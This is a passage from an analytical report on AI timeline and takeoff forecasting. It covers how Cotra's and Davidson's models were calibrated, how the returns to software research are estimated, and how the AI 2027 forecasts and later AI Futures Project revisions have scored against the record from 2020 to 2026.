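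The update undermines Alexander's claim that she had little room to move the date. Reasonable people could have made most of the changes in 2020, and together the changes moved the date by a decade without correcting the input that was most wrong. The commenter also noted that she attributed them largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and that her date moved in the same direction as opinion. This is consistent with opinion coming first, but also with an honest rethink of assumptions that no measurement could settle.

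Cotra described pressure both to revise her forecast slowly and to move it earlier. A large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her social circle expected AI soon, and nearly all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late.

The dispute widened in late 2025, when Yudkowsky asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy who expected AI within 30 years had real influence over its money before ChatGPT came out. He didn't count merely tolerating dissent as influence. Someone familiar with the organisation's work replied that most of its AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with earlier dates or higher risks than those he described. This claim is from memory, and outsiders can't easily check it.

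Another reply cited a 2017 forecasting exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose views Yudkowsky had also criticised. The eight participants' median years for human-level AI ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so Davidson's earlier date wasn't a reaction to it.

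If the people around Cotra mostly expected AI before 2050, pressure from them would have moved her forecast earlier. Pressure from the wider world would have moved it later, but it should also have led her to forecast less spending on training. Instead, she forecast far more than the superforecasters did two years later. It is hard to think of a group that would have been comfortable with both her spending forecast and her date.

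A milder version of the charge has better evidence. Karnofsky wrote that he moved his estimates somewhat later because extraordinary claims carry a burden of proof. He expected to feel "mild surprise" if AI hadn't arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he said 50%. Cotra likewise lengthened the halving time she had found, and she gave her reasons. That one adjustment moved her date by about seven years, and it can be explained without a hidden motive.

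The model's forecast depends heavily on the parameter values its user chooses. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to the value he thought most likely, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, and asked why its users don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

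## What can a forecasting error reveal about takeoff speed?

Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, but that error doesn't show that the takeoff Davidson predicted was too slow. The length of takeoff depends on how research goes once AI does most of it, and AI didn't do most of it in any year from 2020 to 2025. Modellers use a parameter called the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that follow from one doubling of research input. They estimate r from years when people did the research and assume it will stay the same when AI does.

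The estimate requires growth rates for algorithmic progress and research input. Data from 2020 to 2025 give a rough rate for algorithmic progress, but the available measures of research input differ widely.

### From a growth rate to r

Most models of this kind use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* in roughly this form:

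*growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β*

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research input per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better.

Suppose research input grows at a steady rate. If efficiency grew too fast, A^β would outgrow E^λ and progress would slow down. If efficiency grew too slowly, progress would speed up. It therefore settles at the rate where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, so β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of E. Dividing by β gives:

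*growth of A = r × growth of E, where r = λ / β*

Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so 3x a year counts as ln 3, or about 1.1. Davidson's starting rate of algorithmic progress comes from the same relation.

r matters so much once AI does the research because better algorithms then enlarge the research workforce. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example that starts with 1,000 AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips. They take a year to double the total research done so far, and the next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is above 1, efficiency has more than doubled by then, so the same chips run more than 2,000 researchers and the second doubling takes less than a year. Progress keeps speeding up, which Davidson calls a software singularity. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless somebody adds chips.

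### One rate of progress, three values of r

If algorithms improve 3x a year, r equals ln 3 divided by the natural log of the factor by which research input grows each year. The table gives r for three growth rates and shows what each value would mean after full automation, assuming that the stock of chips is fixed, that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and that r stays constant.

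The table also assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, which is close to Davidson's rough estimate. He guessed that a doubling took 40,000 researcher-years when he wrote his report and would take 100 times as many by the time AI could do all the work. But developers could then run about 100 million AI researchers.

| Growth in research input | r that fits 3x a year | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
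|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19x a year (Davidson's starting setting) | 6.3 | 56% | about 2 months |
| 2.4x a year (Crox's setting) | 1.25 | 87% | about 6 months |
| 4x a year | 0.8 | 119% | about 25 months |

All three rows fit the observed rate of progress exactly, but a thousandfold improvement takes two months in the first row and two years in the last. Even two years would be fast, since the same improvement takes more than six years at 3x a year. So although a value of r below 1 rules out ever-faster progress on fixed hardware, it still allows a burst of very fast progress just after full automation.

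Crox's re-run used the middle row, which keeps Davidson's r and raises input growth. If he had left input growth at 19% and raised r to 6.3, the model would have fitted the past just as well but predicted a far more abrupt takeoff. A better fit to the past is therefore no evidence that the chosen r is right. Davidson's random runs could not have included an r of 6.3, because he sampled r only between 0.8 and 5.

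A large forecasting error can leave r unchanged. In logarithms, algorithms improved about five times as fast as in Davidson's starting settings. If research input also grew five times as fast as he assumed, his r was correct. Growth of 2.4x a year is almost exactly five times as fast as 1.19x in logarithms, which is why Crox didn't have to change r.

### How fast did research input grow?

Davidson took his input data from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, which counted the people publishing research papers. After adjustments for salaries and inflation, input grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language and 42% in research on graphs. The observed 3x a year is 110% in the same logarithmic units, and dividing that by the 36% for language gives an r of about 3.

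Company data give lower values of r. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6x a year, which would imply an r of 2.3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a measure of labour at AI companies that grows about 2.3x a year, which would give an r of 1.3. The paper also counts compute for experiments as a research input, with a weight of two thirds, so combined input grows about 3.2x a year and r falls to about 0.95.

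These values of r fall on both sides of 1, and they all assume algorithmic progress of 3x a year. With Crox's input growth, r is 0.5 if progress is 1.57x a year, the slowest estimate in the earlier comparison, and 2 if it is 6x a year.

Better data exist for computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, test each proposed change, so Epoch AI could compare the number of tests with the resulting gains over time. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, about one standard error below the threshold of 1. Its median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were above 1. But each of those estimates relies on a single average growth rate, and Epoch gives Stockfish more weight.

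Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes a more positive view of the empirical evidence and concludes that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Nobody disputes that this is possible, but there is disagreement about whether a chess program, or a field's average growth over several years, is a good guide to AI research.

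### Which parameters can the record test?

Davidson ranked the parameters of his model by how much they changed takeoff speed. The next table gives the ranking from his summary for Open Philanthropy, alongside what evidence from 2020 to 2025 can show about each parameter. A dash marks parameters that aren't on his list of seven.

| Parameter | Best guess | Rank | How far 2020 to 2025 tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
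| Growth in spending and training compute before wake-up | 1.9x and about 2.3x a year | – | well; both were too low |
| Growth in software research input before wake-up | 1.19x a year | – | fairly well, but the measures disagree |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.25 (range 0.8 to 5) | 4 | only with good input data |
| Loss from researchers working in parallel, λ | set separately from r | 3 | hardly; growth rates give only the ratio λ/β |
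| Compute requirement for full automation | 1e36 FLOP | 1 | poorly; the record gives only a rough lower limit |
| Gap between 20% and full automation | 4 orders of magnitude (range 1 to 8) | 2 | poorly; nobody has measured the share automated |
| How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | somewhat easier | 5 | poorly |
| How far AI labour can make up for tasks only people can do | automating half the tasks raises output at most 8x | 6 | hardly at all |
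| How far longer thinking can replace training | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more | 7 | partly; reasoning models show some effect but not its limit |
| How far AI labour can replace compute for experiments | limited | – | hardly at all |

The record from 2020 to 2025 tests investment growth best, but the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff don't include any growth rate of investment. Faster investment makes takeoff start sooner, but we can infer little from it about what happens afterwards, when AI's own research changes the pace.

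The simulation builds its automation curve from two numbers, the compute required for full automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% automation. If someone raises the full requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP because they think the hardest tasks need more compute, but leaves the 20% requirement at 1e32, the simulation stretches the curve in both directions. This lowers the requirement for 5% automation more than tenfold, so wake-up, which happens at 6%, comes sooner only because of the curve's shape. Testing that shape would require measuring the automated share at several levels of compute, and there is no reliable measurement at even one.

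*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a simulation with separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each combining capital, labour and effective compute. The modeller has to decide how well a large supply of one input makes up for a shortage of another. For hardware research, Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up progress about 100-fold. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of equipment.

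The conclusions of other models also depend heavily on this choice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is below 1, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only to a ceiling set by the available compute. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, and in that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI labour. If the elasticity is above 1, a software-only explosion looks at least possible.

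Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where labour has no ceiling but counts for only a third of research input. With the number of chips fixed, this cuts the effective returns to about a third of r, or well below 1 on their estimate. An explosion would require an r above 3, and only one of the three values in the first table, 6.3, is that high.

People can be a bottleneck too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI helps research by letting more AI researchers run on the same chips and by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do, and the slower of these effects determines whether progress accelerates. A high r estimated from training efficiency would then be of little use for predicting acceleration if the last few human tasks were very hard to automate.

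None of these bottlenecks shows up in growth rates from 2020 to 2025, because companies added staff and compute at the same time. To measure how well labour replaces compute, a researcher needs cases where one grew much faster than the other.

### The case for a new calibration

Davidson's choice of r is the clearest link between the forecasting error and takeoff. He divided the 52% annual growth in algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet by the 20% growth in research input for computer vision and got about 2.5. He then halved this to 1.25 to match Cotra's adjustment of the ImageNet rate. His takeoff model therefore includes the same adjustment that made her forecast of algorithmic progress less accurate.

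Later evidence hardly supports that adjustment. Without it, r would be 2.5, which Davidson estimated would bring full automation forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. Keeping r at 1.25 therefore needs another justification.

The data were also narrow. The output figure came from one image benchmark and the input figure from counts of authors in one subfield, which Davidson called shaky. He suspected that real input growth was lower than any of the three subfields suggested, because author counts may not track the number of full-time researchers and the newcomers were probably mostly young. Lower input growth would mean a higher r.

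Both forecasters also mostly used constant rates, although algorithmic progress seems to have sped up after April 2024. An average over the whole period could hide a change in r or in how fast companies added researchers and compute.

Uncertainty is another reason. Davidson sampled r from a range wide enough to cover most of the values above. But r and past input growth are linked, because high values of both would imply faster progress than anyone observed. None of the correlations he lists as most important connects the two.

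The forecasts of growth in spending, training compute and algorithmic efficiency were all too low. Errors in the same direction suggest a common cause, such as a general caution about extreme numbers, which may also affect estimates of parameters that nobody can yet check. But these errors have opposite effects on r, because underestimating algorithmic progress makes r too low, while underestimating research input makes it too high.

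### The case against

Five years of steady growth amount to little more than one observation, because the same investment boom drove growth in every year and the estimates of algorithmic progress are rough. Even the much more detailed Stockfish data don't rule out an r above 1.

Part of the measured progress may also have come from larger training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates of r come from a period when compute grew rapidly. Those estimates may be too high, because some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only with larger runs. This could be a reason to keep r at 1.25, though Davidson gave a different one. Epoch AI raised a similar concern about its own estimates, because better hardware may have let researchers try more complex algorithms.

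Those estimates also measure training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends at least partly on how efficiently developers can run AI systems that do research. Training efficiency and running efficiency can improve at different rates, and nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both.

The biggest obstacle to inferring takeoff speed from these errors is that research was never mostly automated between 2020 and 2025. Economists have tested the underlying growth models on economies that grow a few percent a year, far more slowly than an intelligence explosion would. At extreme speeds, limits that hardly matter today could become important, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips can run only so fast. The returns to research may also fall as algorithms approach their physical limits, as Greenblatt noted in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review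 of a later takeoff model. He listed this decline among the hardest and most important questions about takeoff, along with how much better AI gets at research as its training compute grows. Data from 2020 to 2025 could not have settled either question.

On balance, the forecasting error is a good reason to raise the growth rates of inputs and to stop halving r by default. It is a much weaker reason to choose any particular higher value, because the uncertainty about research input is larger than the change from 1.25 to 2.5. It provides almost no evidence about how well AI labour can replace compute or people.

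### A fairer test of calibration

A modeller could fit the parameters to data from before 2020, enter the research input from 2020 to 2025, and compare the predicted progress with what happened. The ImageNet figures give an r of about 2.5. If OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6x a year is a fair measure of input, the model predicts progress of 3.2x a year, close to the usual estimate. With r halved, as in Davidson's adjustment, it predicts 1.8x, so Davidson would have done better on this test without the adjustment.

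The result depends on measuring input the same way in both periods. If the modeller estimates r from author counts but uses Ho and Whitfill's figure of 3.2x a year for combined growth in labour and compute, the prediction jumps to about 18x. Crox's version has a similar problem, because his r of 1.25 derives from author counts but he chose the 2.4x growth in research input because it gave the right answer.

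The test should also separate an error in r from an error in the forecast of inputs. A modeller in 2020 who used an r of 2.5 but expected research input to keep growing 20% a year, as it had in computer vision, would have predicted progress of only about 1.7x a year, which would have been too low even if r was right.

A score should reflect how much probability a model gave to what happened, which a comparison of medians ignores. Suppose 2% of one model's random runs come close to the observed growth, and 10% of another's do. The second deserves five times the credit, even if both medians were too low. A very wide distribution doesn't automatically score well, because it spreads its probability over many outcomes that didn't happen.

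Davidson's random runs could be used to test how much the 2020 to 2025 record reveals about takeoff speed. Excluding draws that implied too much automation at the time has already reduced the median gap between 20% and full automation from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened takeoff by about a year. A modeller could go further and give more weight to runs that match the growth of 2020 to 2025. Some of those runs would combine a high r with slow input growth, and others a low r with fast input growth. If their takeoffs still ranged from months to decades, the modeller would have learned little about takeoff speed from the record.

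The same exercise would estimate input growth and returns, r, together, which would stop modellers from choosing one first and then adjusting the other to fit. Each plausible rate of input growth would have its own range for r, and the simulation would draw the two as a pair. This would probably produce a wider range of takeoff speeds than a fixed r, but it would exclude combinations of input growth and r that contradict the record.

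Experiments could provide evidence that the historical data lack. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much a shortage of compute slows them down. They also suggest measuring how much of the improvement in software comes from better data, and running studies at different scales. If teams with a tenth of the usual compute still made nearly normal progress, AI labour could probably replace much of the compute used in experiments, and that result would be more informative about takeoff speed than another year of the existing trend.

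### Forecasting when all inputs rise together

Some forecasts can avoid the problem of estimating r. Whitfill and colleagues asked how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency together determine the time horizon, and that compute for experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. In the steady state, algorithms then improve at r times the growth of compute, so the effects of training and research can be combined:

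*growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute*

Here k is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates, so k × (1 + r) is the ratio of those two rates and can be calculated without knowing k or r separately. If compute growth falls by half, growth in the time horizon also falls by half.

The argument requires k to stay constant as models get larger. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95% after they corrected for models with too much or too little training data for their size. But they tested only two families, and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

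They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. The delay for month-long tasks is longer, at seven years, if AI must succeed 80% of the time. If returns to compute are diminishing, and there is some evidence of this from the largest models, even week-long tasks at a 50% success rate would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

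The same framework gives an estimate of algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9x to 37x. Accounting for human researchers hardly changes the forecast. If staff kept growing 1.6x a year while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

This is a sensible way to calibrate a forecast as long as compute and human labour remain the main inputs. It can't show whether AI systems doing research will cause a takeoff, because the model doesn't include them. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they assume there is no software-only singularity, and that their forecast applies only until one begins.

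By late 2026, that limit was starting to matter. If METR is right that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, compute growth is already becoming a poorer guide to progress, and forecasters need to know how much research AI can do and how much compute limits that research.

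## Have newer models changed their calibration, and do they forecast better?

Newer models no longer derive the compute requirement from the brain. They extrapolate from what AI can already do, which makes them easier to check than Cotra's model, but they have not yet proved more accurate. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which produces the best-known of these models, pushed back its date for automated coding by several years. It then brought the date forward in each 2026 revision. The model's first hard test came in November 2026, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%.

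### From brains to time horizons

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates programming, then AI research, and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They published it with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One of the forecast's methods was to extrapolate METR's time horizon until it seemed long enough for superhuman coding.

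The forecasters gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four. These times never add up to more than 50 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon reaches any length within about four years, almost regardless of where it starts.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal made this curve a main target, arguing that neither theory nor data gave much support to a curve that practically guarantees an early date. titotal also objected that the project presented the scenario as the product of rigorous modelling, with five research appendices and simulation code, even though the scenario's dates weren't any author's median forecast.

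Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear passages, promised to fix most of them and awarded a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the criticisms overturned their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. One of the forecasters later apologised in a reply on *tdko's shortform*, a series of short forum posts, because a curve they had published was a simplified version of the model. He thought it reasonable for people to judge the team on that curve.

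Later data support titotal's doubts about the curve, but they don't support a slower forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability since 2023 and tested each curve on held-out data. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, had sped up. The best fit was two steady trends, the second faster than the first, which is weak evidence for a trend that keeps getting steeper. Epoch thinks reasoning models probably caused the speed-up.

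The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that, like Davidson's, is built around effective compute and lets AI contribute to research. The modeller chooses the time horizon an AI would need to be an "automated coder" and works out how much effective compute would produce that horizon. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it.

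The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated.

Some news articles treated this as a change in the authors' own forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in the coverage. A model's output and its author's forecast can be far apart. The 2025 model gave December 2028 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model.

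Epoch AI kept more of the older approach in GATE, a model of AI and the economy that it released in 2025. Effective compute still determines the share of tasks that AI can automate, and the user still sets the compute required for full automation. The main change is that investors decide how much to spend based on the returns they expect, whereas Davidson set the growth rates of investment in advance. This makes GATE more useful for studying how automation would spread through the economy than for predicting when it would happen, because the date still depends on a compute requirement that nobody has measured.

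### Why the modellers came to distrust time horizons

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted an alternative to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen as effective compute grows, and their different answers lead to vastly different forecast dates.

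Kokotajlo's revisions illustrate the first problem. He had assumed that an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that one judgement brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

Benchmark results also differ greatly from results inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmarks or *AI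 2027* implied.

The August version of the model can set the compute requirement with two other measures. The first is coding speed-up, or "uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The modellers estimate today's speed-up and how quickly it is growing, and the simulation calculates how much more effective compute is needed before AI can do all the coding. They give this method the most weight because the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder is easier to estimate than the corresponding time horizon.

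The second measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points a year. The modellers extrapolate this trend to a level of revenue they associate with an automated coder. Although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, they assumed current growth was five- to sevenfold a year because they expected a slowdown.

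Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely tied to programming ability. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. Readers objected in the project's comment section that competition could hold revenue down while capabilities rise, and one thought that much of 2026's revenue came from pilot schemes and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

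### Kokotajlo's calculation

The speed-up method has a simple version that needs only three numbers:

*months left = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))*

The formula subtracts one because a speed-up of 1x means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding 2x as fast in August 2026, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the automated coder arrives about 21 months later, in May 2028.

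| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
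| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 53 | January 2031 |

The required speed-up has little effect on the wait. Using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. An error in the present speed-up matters most when the true figure is close to 1x, since 1.04x is more than four doublings behind 2x.

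The present speed-up is hard to estimate. METR's compromised follow-up trial with programmers gave a range of 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treated the low end as roughly a lower bound. At the high end, a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and Kokotajlo presumed that the speed-up for coding alone would be higher.

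The estimate of the doubling time also relies on reports from Anthropic's staff. They reported a speed-up of 1.25x for a model from September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Speed-up minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

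If staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. A different mix of people, or more enthusiasm for AI in general, could explain part of the apparent growth.

A reader raised the more basic objection that AI can make a programmer much faster without being able to work alone. Suppose AI does 95% of a programmer's work instantly and none of the remaining 5%. The programmer becomes 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but the company still can't fire anyone. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task. That assumption may well be right, but a growing speed-up is poor evidence for it.

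### Does agreement between the methods count as evidence?

Forecasts based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder with Kokotajlo's settings. This agreement is weak evidence, though Kokotajlo took it as a reason to be somewhat more confident because he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head.

All three methods use the same simulation, with the same projections of compute and staff and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They differ only in how they set the compute requirement, so an error anywhere else in the simulation would affect all three. Much of the data for the speed-up and revenue methods also comes from Anthropic.

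The parameters leave plenty of room for judgement. Suppose an automated coder corresponds to 30 times today's revenue. A modeller who expects revenue to keep growing tenfold a year would forecast one in 18 months, while a modeller who expects fivefold growth would forecast one in 25. Someone who already believes in a particular date may find the parameters that produce it more plausible, even without calculating the result. The AI Futures Project says that its members tried not to look at results before setting parameters but may have been biased subconsciously. Lifland saw the results of the simple speed-up model before setting his parameters for that method.

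Changing the forecaster moved the forecast more than changing the method did. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, although they had built the model together and had the same data. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected. Agreement between forecasts would be stronger evidence if several people each calibrated the same method without knowing the others' results.

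The forecast changed despite the agreement. Within three months, the same authors had concluded that it was much too slow.

### How has *AI 2027* scored?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the dated numbers in *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote, by comparing the actual pace of change in each quantity with the predicted pace. They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

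The average hid a large shortfall in AI's speed-up of research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff, which had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction were much closer to their predicted levels. Revenue was at about 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded it.

In August 2026 the authors raised the overall figure from 65% to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and they didn't grade the compute of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they had too little data. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but some of the rise may come from the change in what they graded.

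The scenario's predictions about events were also mixed. It predicted that AI would automate much of coding in early 2026, which the authors consider very close to what happened. It also predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute, but there was no sign of that. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario. The biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen.

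The grade can be converted into a date for automated coding, which the scenario has arriving 21 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of that pace it takes 28 months, until August 2027, and the range of 70% to 90% gives dates between March and October 2027. Kokotajlo counted this as further agreement with his other methods, although the date is nine months earlier than the one from his simple calculation. He pointed out that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

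Even with these misses, *AI 2027* made a better short-run forecast than Cotra or Davidson, whose models implied almost nothing specific about AI in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress over the preceding 18 months than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* did well by comparison, with actual progress running at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

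### Revisions in both directions

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors kept 2027 because it was still the most likely year. A median can be later than the most likely year if a forecast gives substantial probability to much later dates.

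The medians below are for different milestones, so a change between rows can reflect a new target as well as a new opinion.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
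| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder target than an automated coder. AI counts as one if a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the change in April. METR had moved to its new set of tasks, and results for the latest models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon to one year. The rapid adoption of coding agents also influenced both forecasters. Anthropic's coding tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

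The next large revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). The group had published its previous forecast less than three months earlier. In Kokotajlo's version of that forecast, which was the fastest, fewer than 4% of outcomes had a speed-up that large by November.

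All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They estimate that the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they put it far behind. Research may have accelerated that quickly, but such a large swing also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

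Part of the update consists of new extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
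| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Few of the model's runs match METR's estimate, so the February date comes from parameter combinations that the authors had considered unlikely. Requiring the runs to also match an estimated 1.2x speed-up in May moves the date later, because the typical run that reaches 1.7x by November was accelerating faster than that.

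Like the three August methods, the other rows are not independent of each other. Most rely on the METR report or on data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single influence on their forecasts. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The size of the surprise also depends on which METR figure they use. If they start from the 1.4x figure that includes other companies' models, and again attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, they get a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would have been much less surprising under the model.

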